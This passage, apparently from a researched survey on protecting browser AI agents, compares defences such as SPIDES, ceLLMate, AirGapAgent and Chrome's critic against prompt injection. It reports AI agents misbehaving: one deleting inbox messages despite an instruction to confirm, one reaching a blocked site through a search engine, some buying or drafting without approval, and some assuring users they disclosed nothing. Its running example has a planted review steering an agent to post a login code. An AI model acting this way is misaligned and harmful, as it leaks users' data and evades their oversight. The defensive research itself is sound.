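| Browser action | On a trusted site | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page, waiting, switching tabs | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Filling in a field or choosing an option, without submitting | Either policy is enough | Either policy is enough |
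| Opening an address, clicking, pressing a key, submitting, answering a dialog | Trusted Action | Either policy is enough |
| Running arbitrary code in the browser | Blocked | Blocked |

If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

The rules are stricter on trusted sites because the user has accounts there, and a click could place an order or delete a file. SPIDES can't reliably detect whether the user is logged in, so it treats every click on a trusted site as if it could have such an effect. A click on any other site can still send data out, but the user has no account there to misuse.

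For actions that only send data, the "either policy" rule lets useful transfers through. If the agent has read nothing untrusted, SPIDES treats a transfer as serving the user's request and allows it, even to a site that isn't among the data's permitted readers. Once untrusted content could have influenced the agent, data may go only to those readers.

### Maya's return under SPIDES

Suppose Maya trusts both the shop and her webmail provider, which displays orders in a summary card. The agent can see the heading "Order number", but the number is a separate item that only Maya and the webmail site may read. The shop is not a permitted reader because a mail provider can hardly list every shop in advance.

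In the first case, the provider has verified that the message came from the shop and labels the order number as trusted. The agent sees the heading with a placeholder beside it. It opens the shop's site, where another placeholder hides the planted review, and enters the order number's placeholder in the return form. Typing requires either Permitted Flow or Trusted Action. Permitted Flow fails because the shop is not a permitted reader, but Trusted Action holds, so the agent can type. Clicking Submit requires Trusted Action, which still holds, so the agent finishes the return without asking Maya anything.

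If the provider instead labels everything in incoming mail as untrusted, typing the number fails both policies, and SPIDES prompts Maya to approve it. SPIDES checks the click on Submit separately. The number has never entered the agent's context, so the context is still trusted and the click needs no approval.

| Integrity of the order number | Is the shop a permitted reader? | Does the agent reveal the number in webmail? | Where SPIDES asks Maya |
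|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | No | No | Nowhere |
| Untrusted | No | No | Typing the number |
| Untrusted | Yes | No | Nowhere |
| Untrusted | No | Yes | Opening the shop, typing the number and clicking Submit |

If the agent types the untrusted number and presses Enter in a single action, that action counts as a submission on a trusted site and needs approval, even when the shop is a permitted reader. In the worst case, the agent reveals the number unnecessarily, and Maya must then approve every page it opens and every click it makes on a trusted site.

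The planted review stays behind its placeholder unless the agent reveals it. If the agent reveals it and follows the instructions, the agent is already working in an untrusted context. Typing the login code into the question box then fails both policies, because the context is untrusted and the shop is not a permitted reader of Maya's mail. Typing her address passes, because the shop is allowed to have it. But the click that would publish the address requires Trusted Action, so SPIDES stops and asks. The same rule stopped the leak of the recovery email address on the simulated social network.

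### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues built a test called MicroNet because existing tests had no labels on parts of pages and no harmless tasks that move data between sites. It has 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. The imaginary user trusts 16 of them. Of the 56 ordinary tasks, 22 require moving data from one site to another. There are also 56 attacks, half meant to leak data and half meant to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The attacks arrive through attackers' own sites, posts on trusted sites and third-party frames.

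The researchers wanted to test the guardrails, not the models' own resistance. Whenever an attacker's instruction reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's reply with the actions the attacker wanted. A guardrail therefore had to work even when the model was completely compromised. The researchers kept the models' real replies for the six attacks that used false data instead of instructions.

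They compared SPIDES with SOPGuard, with no defence, and with UCM, an earlier system that hides text written by a site's users. They ran everything five times with each of five models. The completion rates in the table combine their separate figures for tasks where the agent's actions depend on hidden data and tasks where they don't.

| | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
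| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 68% | 86% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 43% | 77% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 67% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 58% | 69% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| Attacks that succeeded, range across models | 57.5–95.7% | 53.2–73.2% | 4.6–6.8% | 0% |

No attack got past SPIDES with any model, and agents using it completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks. With three of the models, it lowered task completion by between 5 and 11 percentage points compared with no defence.

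With Opus 5.5, SPIDES did better than no defence. Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked some tasks because the attachments contained passwords or phishing messages, and hiding the attachments from the main model prevented some of these blocks. This side effect could disappear if Anthropic changed its classifiers.

SOPGuard's poor result on MicroNet is consistent with its perfect score on SOPBench. SOPBench contains only leaks between origins, which SOPGuard was designed to stop, while MicroNet also includes leaks within one site and unauthorised actions that leak no data.

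UCM stopped every attack that used instructions. It failed only against the six attacks that used false data, which succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues put such attacks in a separate category in their survey because the planted text contains no command. An example would be an email to Maya with a false order number. A guardrail that keeps the agent from reading strangers' instructions can still let false information from a stranger affect what the agent does.

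The researchers also extended UCM to hide the isolated model's answers from the main model. This version, UCM+, blocked every attack, as SPIDES did. SPIDES completed more tasks than UCM+ with every model, largely because its agent can reveal a hidden value when it needs one to choose the next step.

This flexibility requires more approvals. SPIDES requested an average of 1.84 per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, which checks far less. To compare the systems on equal terms, the researchers added approval requests to the others until all gave the same guarantees. With up to eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and UCM with every model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the cost of running the agent, to an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task.

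SPIDES avoids some pointless approval requests. In one task, the agent had to carry a loudspeaker's name from one site to another to check a discount. SOPGuard required approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES required it in four, and never merely because the name was moving between sites.

### What the guarantee depends on

The score of zero follows from the design if its assumptions hold. They held in MicroNet because the researchers wrote the labels, chose the trusted sites and simulated the user. The test is good evidence that the software enforces its rules against a hijacked model, but it can't show how often the assumptions would hold on the open web.

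SPIDES depends on correct labels, and it would give no warning if one were missing. If the shop forgot to mark customer reviews as untrusted, SPIDES would treat them as trusted by default. The agent would read the planted review directly, its context would still count as trusted, and it could post Maya's address without triggering a request. If the shop forgot to mark the address as private, SPIDES would treat it as public.

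Maya's list of trusted sites also has to be right. If she left out her webmail, SPIDES would treat her messages as public and let them go anywhere. If she listed a malicious site, its operator could label an injection as trusted. Attackers could also compromise an honest site by tampering with its code and labels. Zverev and colleagues leave that danger to existing web defences.

SPIDES also can't distinguish between recipients on the same site. It treats the shop's returns department and the strangers who read its question box as the same recipient. In Maya's case, the click on the Post button gives SPIDES another chance to stop the leak, but a shared document that saves every keystroke has no such button. If untrusted text got an agent to copy a private note into a public document on the same site, the typing would satisfy Permitted Flow and publish the note immediately.

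Leaks without an attacker are a larger gap. When the agent has read nothing untrusted, Trusted Action holds, and the agent may type private data into any site. An agent that carelessly mentioned Maya's health in the comment box of the return form wouldn't break any rule. Hiding values reduces this risk, because an agent can't repeat what it hasn't read, but agents in MicroNet revealed between one and three hidden values per task on average. The trade union leak could also get through, because SPIDES would let an agent that had read about the membership on a trusted page choose the union option on the event form.

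Costa and colleagues accept a similar limit in FIDES, which guarantees protection only against explicit flows. Ruling out implicit flows would mean forbidding an agent to write anything public after reading anything private, which would make the agent useless for most errands, including Maya's.

Finally, the guarantee depends on whoever answers the approval requests. MicroNet's simulated user approved every harmless request and refused every request that an attacker had influenced. SPIDES needs that user because it asks a person to decide on any action that breaks a policy. UCM+ never asks for approval, so its perfect score did not rely on anyone's judgement. If a revealed review led Maya's agent to try to post her login code, SPIDES would stop and ask her. But if she had just approved the order number and clicked Approve again out of habit, the code would appear in the question box.

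## The view that the user should approve sensitive steps

SPIDES prompts Maya only when its rules can't settle a step. Another view makes her the main safeguard, and her agent may prepare a sensitive step but needs her approval to carry it out. Its supporters argue that only the user knows what they want to disclose and to whom. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a developer's rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct someone who books through a specialist travel service and share too much for someone who never wants an agent to send those details.

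Browsers already ask before a site uses the camera or location. People understand these requests partly because they have usually just done something to cause them. Someone who clicks "find a shop near me" knows why the browser then asks for their location. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that such checks assume a person performs each action and sees each page. When an agent does the browsing, the user may get a request about a page they have never looked at, so the request itself has to explain what is happening.

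### Before, during and after the task

A user can set permissions in advance, approve each sensitive action as it comes up, watch the agent work, or check the results afterwards.

Permissions set in advance interrupt the user least. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". A research system, *AC4A* (2026), converts a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a formal permission that the user can review. Such permissions can be hard to take back. Deleting one in AC4A may change nothing if another permission covers the same data, and Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

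Approval at the moment of action gives the user more control, but products differ in when they ask. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission attached, and the researchers could not switch this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. Under the "Needs approval" setting, Claude asked only some of the time. It created one email draft without asking and said the user's request had implied permission.

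An approval step is a deterministic guardrail only if fixed code decides when to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Guardio's *Scamlexity*, published in August 2025 by a company that sells protection against scams, describes similar inconsistency in Comet. The researchers built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused, in others it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout, and in others it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, and Comet may have changed since, but the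 test shows that an agent that pauses in one run may not pause in the next. To make the pause reliable, the browser's own code would have to require approval whenever an agent uses a saved card.

A user who supervises an agent live can step in without being asked. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this kind of supervision on 16 web pages, each designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a pre-ticked box. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an earlier OpenAI web agent, doing the other eight. They could stop a recording if they disagreed with the agent. Compared with participants working alone, supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often on ten pages, equally often on four and less often on two. On one of those two, which wrongly implied that visitors had to register, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%.

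The participants mostly succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. They noticed slightly fewer manipulative designs than when working alone, because they looked only where the agent was looking. Maya would probably be surprised by a post in the question box, if she saw it in time. But watching the whole errand would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

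Reviewing an agent's work afterwards makes sense when the work has not yet taken effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes engineers at Adobe and Nuro who let agents write code unattended and then review the finished changes. However, the 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. Review is less useful for leaks, because strangers may have read Maya's login code by the time she finds it in the question box. It could still prompt her to delete the post and secure her account if she reads a record kept by the harness. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, because agents in AgentTell often assured users that they had disclosed nothing.

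### What a request should show

A useful approval request shows the user what data the agent would send, to whom, and why, and whether a stranger's text could have influenced the step. The table compares a bad request with a good one at two points in Maya's errand.

| Step | Bad request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the order number into the return form | "Your agent wants to send information from your webmail to the shop. Allow?" | "Enter order number 48213 in the shop's return form. Source: the shop's email of November 28. Who can read it: the shop. You asked: 'Find my order number and fill in the return form.' Text by strangers read so far: none." |
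| Posting the login code in the question box | "Your agent wants to send information from your webmail to the shop. Allow?" | "Post login code 906152 in the shop's question box. Source: an email from your bank. Who can read it: anyone. You asked: 'Find my order number and fill in the return form.' Text by strangers read so far: one customer review." |

The bad request, like SOPGuard's pop-up, is identical for both steps, so Maya can't tell the theft from the errand. The good request gives her several chances to notice the problem, and the words "login code" may be enough. The good request states the purpose in her own words because an injection could control the agent's stated reason.

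OpenAI's warning about unverified links is somewhere in between. The warning shows the full address, but OpenAI doesn't describe anything in it that identifies the private data, so the user has to spot that data in the address.

The harness can't easily fill in every part of the good request. Labels like those in SPIDES could supply the data's source, but a browser can't distinguish the shop's public question box from its private return form. The line about strangers could also be wrong. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

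Even an accurate description of the next action can leave out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so the request looks fine. Maya would face the same problem if her agent put the login code into a draft question and then asked to post "the draft".

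The researchers propose quoting the user's original instruction, showing the exact action as the software recorded it, and stating the combined effect of this step and the earlier ones. The user can open the evidence behind that statement. The researchers compared this design with three simpler ones by having 80 volunteers each judge six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
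|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each design. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than Maya would be after weeks of harmless requests.

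### How people respond to repeated requests

The largest study of repeated requests comes from Anthropic and concerns Claude Code, its programming agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research vendor run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

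Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some then turn off the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a command but not what it would do.

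Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those, so having a person check after auto mode would have stopped few additional commands. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its main individual and team plans for Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

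Anthropic has an interest in this result, since customers get more work from an agent that doesn't stop for approval. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and a dangerous command is harder to recognise than a request to publish a login code.

Yan's study is closer to Maya's situation. In it, 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Approval requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven, and 35% of those participants let the agent read private messages. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they understood the requests and saw only 18 of them.

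Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have welcomed it. An action outside the original request becomes legitimate if the user knowingly agrees to it, which is the argument for asking the user.

Another group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Including those that ran automatically, 60% of excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% for people who had set no rules. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

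People also rarely notice when an attacker has taken over their agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants do realistic tasks with a compromised agent, such as handling email or choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because they made it seem open about risks. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and are easy to check.

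Together, these studies suggest that a few clear requests work better than many routine ones. At the average rate for SPIDES, ten errands a day would bring Maya about 18 requests, nearly all harmless. Meta's Rule of Two has the same weakness whenever a person has to approve what the agent does. People seem to engage more with a single larger decision. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, although many of the plan rejections may have been about quality rather than safety.

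### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to reduce approval requests is to predict the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as a travel site, to complete a task. The options were to always share, share this time, refuse this time or never share. A quarter of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

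The answers depended heavily on the setting. Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. The answers also depended on how sensitive the data was, which tool requested it, and whether participants believed the task required it. When they wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. Older participants gave fewer standing permissions, while people who used AI often gave more. Seeing the assistant ask for unnecessary data made some participants more cautious.

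The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. One part was a language model given each person's earlier decisions and details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. The other, like a film recommendation system, used the choices of people who had answered similarly. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only the most confident predictions were used, but these covered just 25.9% of requests.

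The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because people had agreed to share in 69% of the decisions tested, and a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same 69%. With no history of a person's decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%. With full history, it still approved 15.2% of the disclosures that people had refused. Its accuracy for payment details was only 59.1%, mostly because it refused when people would have agreed.

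The test also left out every answer that applied only to the current request. These were more than half of the total, and in these cases people wanted the assistant to ask again. The accuracy figures therefore cover only decisions that people were willing to make permanent.

A predicted permission is arguably still consent, because people often consent by delegating. Someone who authorises an accountant to deal with the tax office has agreed to disclosures they will never see. If Maya chooses to use a predictor, knows what it may decide and can overrule it, her consent could cover its decisions in the same way. Wu and colleagues want uncertain cases to go to the user, who could also revoke earlier permissions. A prediction based on answers Maya thought about may even reflect her wishes better than a habitual click.

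Supporters of this view argue that an agent should ask before disclosing personal data because a prediction that the user would agree is not consent. The user may have a new reason to refuse that their past decisions don't reveal, and the prediction is based partly on strangers' choices. If the agent doesn't ask, the user can't object to a disclosure they don't know about.

The first argument seems right about the arrangement as a whole, and the second about each disclosure. Maya can knowingly accept a predictor that is sometimes wrong, but accepting the risk of unwanted disclosures doesn't mean she has agreed to each one. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for her taste in music, but not for a login code.

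A prediction might not protect her from the planted review either. Her history would show that she always lets the shop have her home address, so a predictor given only the type of data and the site requesting it would probably approve posting the address in the public question box.

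## The view that access should be fitted to each task

That predictor doesn't account for Maya's errand, a return, which doesn't require a public post. Some researchers would therefore set an agent's access separately for each task. The same fact can be appropriate to disclose in one task and inappropriate in another, so the agent should have only the access its current task requires.

*Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for writing task-specific limits, uses payments to argue for them. A general-purpose agent will sometimes need to send money, for instance to pay a refund. A permanent rule must either forbid payments, which blocks the refund, or allow them, which makes theft possible even when the agent is only summarising an inbox.

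Such limits could also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In AgentDAM, an agent disclosed a colleague's planned absence in a public comment, which it couldn't have done if it had never received that information.

### Contextual integrity

The theory behind this view is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In her account, no fact is simply private or public. Whether it may flow from one party to another depends on the norms of the setting, and five parameters describe each norm. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, apply the parameters to the actions of AI agents. For Maya's errand, they look like this:

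| Parameter | Order number in the return form | Login code in the question box | Home address in the question box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender (who starts the flow) | Maya, through her agent | The reviewer, through Maya's agent | The reviewer, through Maya's agent |
| Receiver (who gets the information) | The shop's returns staff | Anyone who reads the page | Anyone who reads the page |
| Subject (whose information it is) | Maya | Maya | Maya, and anyone she lives with |
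| Information type | Purchase reference | Login credential | Contact detail |
| Transmission principle (on what terms it may flow) | Maya asked the agent to give it to the shop | The service that issued it meant it for her alone | Maya gave it to the shop for deliveries |
| Proper? | Yes | No | No |

If the shop offers to collect the parcel, the return form may ask for Maya's address. Entering it there is proper because the same address now goes to the returns staff, for a purpose she has chosen.

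Norms can also be out of date. When a new practice breaks a norm, Nissenbaum asks how the practice affects people's interests, which ethical and political values are at stake, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Letting software read a whole mailbox to find one number is such a practice, and it is too new to have settled norms.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a related principle, data minimisation, which requires the personal data an organisation processes to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purposes. Opening an entire inbox to find an order number fits that principle badly. But minimisation mainly concerns how much data an organisation uses, while contextual integrity also covers where the data goes.

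### Selecting the data first

To apply the theory, something has to decide what each task needs. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, give this job to a language model that the outside party can't reach. This model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and all the user's data, and selects the relevant part. A second model talks to the outside party, such as a restaurant taking a booking, and receives only the selection. If $t$ is the task, $U$ is the user's data and $M$ is the minimiser, the selection is

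$$U_{min} = M(t, U)$$

The outside party's questions are not an input to $M$, so they can't enlarge the selection. Even if the second model is tricked, it can reveal only what is in $U_{min}$. When a legitimate question requires more data, as when a doctor's office asks about the user's lifestyle, the system can ask the user.

The researchers tested this against what they call context hijacking, in which the outside party invents circumstances that would make a disclosure appropriate. They created 20 fictional users with 26 facts each, ranging from allergies to social security numbers, and eight tasks, such as booking a table or answering a recruiter's questions. The table shows Gemini Ultra's results on the easier part of the test.

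| | Private facts withheld, plain question | Private facts withheld, hijacking | Relevant facts supplied, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |

This protection made AirGapAgent somewhat less useful, because the minimiser sometimes left out a fact the task needed. On the full test, AirGapAgent withheld 93.2% of private facts under attack when answering multiple-choice questions, and about 84% when answering in its own words.

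These results are stronger evidence for separating the two models than for the minimiser's ability to identify private facts, because Gemini Ultra also produced the labels that defined which facts were private. The researchers checked the labels by hand, but the final set still treated holiday preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview.

On Maya's errand, the minimiser would find the order number and pass it to the second model. That model would never see the login code, so the planted review couldn't trick it into revealing the code. Her address would still be at risk once the second model signed in to her shop account.

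A mailbox is also much harder to handle than the test data, which listed the fictional users' facts as labelled entries. The design assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy, but anyone can email Maya, so a prompt injection in her inbox could reach the minimiser.

### Writing rules for each purpose

An agent with access to little data can still do harm if its actions aren't restricted. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request and fixed code enforces it. The policy-writing model receives the request, descriptions of the agent's tools and any context that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses, but not the contents of incoming emails.

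The policy specifies which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and each rule comes with a reason that a person can check. In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send messages from her account to work addresses if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids it from deleting anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on an agent with file and email tools, running Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14 out of 20 tasks with no policy, 12 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes.

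The researchers then added an email asking for messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded to a particular employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded these messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably authorised it. The result shows how a task's purpose can change whether an action should be allowed, but one planted email and 20 invented tasks can't show how reliably Conseca judges this.

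Conseca, like FIDES, works better with tools whose effects are known than with clicks. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that even a ban on visiting a particular site was hard to enforce by restricting the agent's browser tools. When they blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it reached the site through a search engine.

Their solution is to check the requests that the browser sends to websites. An agent can place an order through many different sequences of clicks, but the browser eventually has to send the shop a request to place it. ceLLMate works as follows:

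1. A website publishes an "agent sitemap", which matches types of web request to meaningful actions, such as viewing a cart or placing an order.
2. The site's developers, or another trusted party, write policies for those actions. One might allow purchases up to a chosen amount.
3. A language model reads the user's request, identifies the sites it involves and selects the smallest set of policies that would allow the task. It sees no web pages.
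4. The user reviews the selection and confirms it.
5. A browser extension checks each request against the selected policies and blocks anything they don't allow.

Policies can also count actions. Without a count, an agent with permission to make a purchase under $50 could make two purchases of $49.

Meng and colleagues tested the selection step on 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks. Three models chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of site. They were less accurate, at 81% to 97%, on the 32 shopping tasks where they also had to fill in details such as a spending limit. Some mistakes gave the agent too little access to finish the task, and others gave it more than it needed.

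To test ceLLMate, the researchers wrote scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote, but the scripts pursued 12 attacker goals, including stealing access tokens and deleting projects. ceLLMate blocked all 12 and made pages take 7% to 15% longer to load. Every attack required an action outside the user's task, so the test shows that the blocking works but not that the policies cover every kind of leak.

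On Maya's errand, ceLLMate would let the agent read her mail and submit a return. The extension would block the agent from posting a public question, because that is a different action, whether the post contained the login code or her address. This makes ceLLMate more useful here than comparing origins, provided that the shop has published an accurate sitemap.

### Chrome's design

Chrome fits access to the task more coarsely, mostly by site. The design Parker published in December 2025 gives each task a set of read-only origins and a set of read-writable origins, where the agent can also click and type. Chrome would keep frames from unrelated origins away from the model, so instructions in an advert beside Maya's inbox couldn't reach her agent.

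The distinction between reading and writing doesn't protect Maya much, because her agent has to type in both her mailbox's search box and the shop's return form.

Her protection therefore depends heavily on the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal. A public post has no obvious role in a return, so the critic should veto it if the description it receives is clear enough. The critic would then give feedback to the main model, which could try another plan. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to Maya. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic catches such actions.

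Chrome's first version simplified the full design by tracking only the read-writable set. This may explain why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026.

Google has since given the agent more access and made it more widely available. In July, Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that Google's Spark assistant could use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials through Chrome, with their permission. McNeal (2026) reported in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that on December 4 Google extended auto browse, Chrome's tool for carrying out web tasks, to a cheaper subscription in the US and India.

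The main protections appear to have stayed the same. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) told Google's business customers in August about the critic, the limits on origins and human approval of high-stakes actions. Chrome also logs the agent's work and, in the browser's history, labels the pages the agent opened in the background. Berschadski doesn't mention whether Chrome now tracks read-only origins separately.

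Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that it is unclear how Chrome decides which origins are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Parker's account answers part of this, since the component that decides receives no untrusted web content. But the account gives neither the criteria nor an error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether Chrome would allow a site that seems relevant but isn't needed.

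The source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, includes settings that make the browser confirm an agent's move to a new origin, either by checking with a server or by asking the user. Another makes the browser request the server's decision but only record it. These settings are off by default in Chromium, but Google can configure Chrome differently, so the code doesn't show which checks users actually have.

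Meng and colleagues make a different criticism, that permission to read or write is too coarse. IT之家's *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”* (2026) reported in November that Google's engineers have proposed somewhat finer controls, which would let browsers limit an agent by site and by type of action, such as clicking or typing. A user could let the agent search a shop but not open an external payment site. The proposal is still a prototype, and it can't distinguish buttons by purpose, so an agent with permission to click could still press "Delete".

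### Vague requests and changing tasks

Systems that derive an agent's limits from the user's request work less well when the request is vague. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this by telling AirGapAgent the general area of a task, such as health care, instead of the task itself. The share of private facts it withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though none of the questions tried to hijack the agent. For film recommendations, the share fell from 95.7% to 50%.

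ceLLMate avoids this danger by refusing. If a user asks it to buy a coffee maker without naming a shop, it grants no access. This is safe but inconvenient, because people often delegate in casual, ambiguous language, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out. If Maya asked her agent to "deal with my emails", it would need access to most of her mailbox or a long list of clarifications.

Conseca has trouble with requests whose details are in untrusted text. A user might ask an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, but the policy-writing model can't read the email to find out what they are. Letting it read the email would help it write a suitable policy, but would also give an attacker a way to influence the policy.

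A task can also change after it begins. Suppose the shop's return form requires Maya to book a collection on a courier's site, which her original request didn't mention. ceLLMate would block that site, because it fixes the permissions once she approves them. It doesn't yet support tasks that develop over several exchanges with the user. AirGapAgent could ask Maya whether to give the courier her address. This brings back approval requests, but an unexpected new recipient is a better reason to interrupt her than a routine step.

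*Sapien* explains that Progent, another research system, gives the result of each tool call to a language model, which rewrites the rules. This could accommodate the courier, but the results may include text from an attacker trying to get the model to loosen the rules.

*Sapien* instead writes its policy from the user's request and makes the rules depend on earlier steps. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest, for example, a rule that would let an agent reply to an email only if the sender had asked for a response. A rule like this can handle a change that someone could foresee from the request, but it is less likely to help with a courier that neither Maya nor the policy-writing model knew about.

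### Attacks within the permitted actions

An attacker may need only the actions that the task allows. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that if a policy lets an agent comment on GitLab, ceLLMate doesn't check what the comments contain. Zverev and colleagues add that ceLLMate doesn't track whether untrusted content has influenced a request that the policy allows.

Suppose the shop is a marketplace, and the seller of Maya's item planted the review. The review could contain an instruction for her agent to put the login code in the return form's comment box, which the seller will read. Maya asked the agent to submit that form, so ceLLMate would allow it. A stricter policy could block free-text comments, but customers sometimes need them to explain what is wrong with an item.

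Limiting the data would work better here. If AirGapAgent's minimiser passed on only the order number, the second model would have no login code to type. SPIDES could also help, because it would prompt Maya before a stranger's text could lead the agent to send the code to the shop.

A dishonest seller could also ask for information that a real return might require, such as Maya's phone number for the courier or her bank details for the refund. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always invent circumstances that make a forbidden disclosure look legitimate. To set the right limit, the agent or its guardrail would have to know whether the seller's reason was true.

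## Can an agent tell a proper request from a deceptive one?

Suppose Maya has sent a parcel back and told her agent to complete the return. The seller emails that her refund is approved and asks for her bank details. An honest seller and a dishonest one could send the same email from the same address, but the agent should comply only if the seller is honest.

Some defences treat every instruction in outside content as hostile, so the agent doesn't have to judge which requests are proper. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this fails because useful tasks often depend on such content, and that no other fixed rule can get every case right either.

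### The cost of distrusting every instruction

*PISanitizer* (2025) describes a tool that strips instructions out of whatever an agent reads. On AgentDojo, the set of tasks used to test FIDES, the tool cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 48% to 3%. It also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 82% to 71%. In 11 of the 13 tasks that the tool made the agent fail, the content included harmless instructions that the agent needed.

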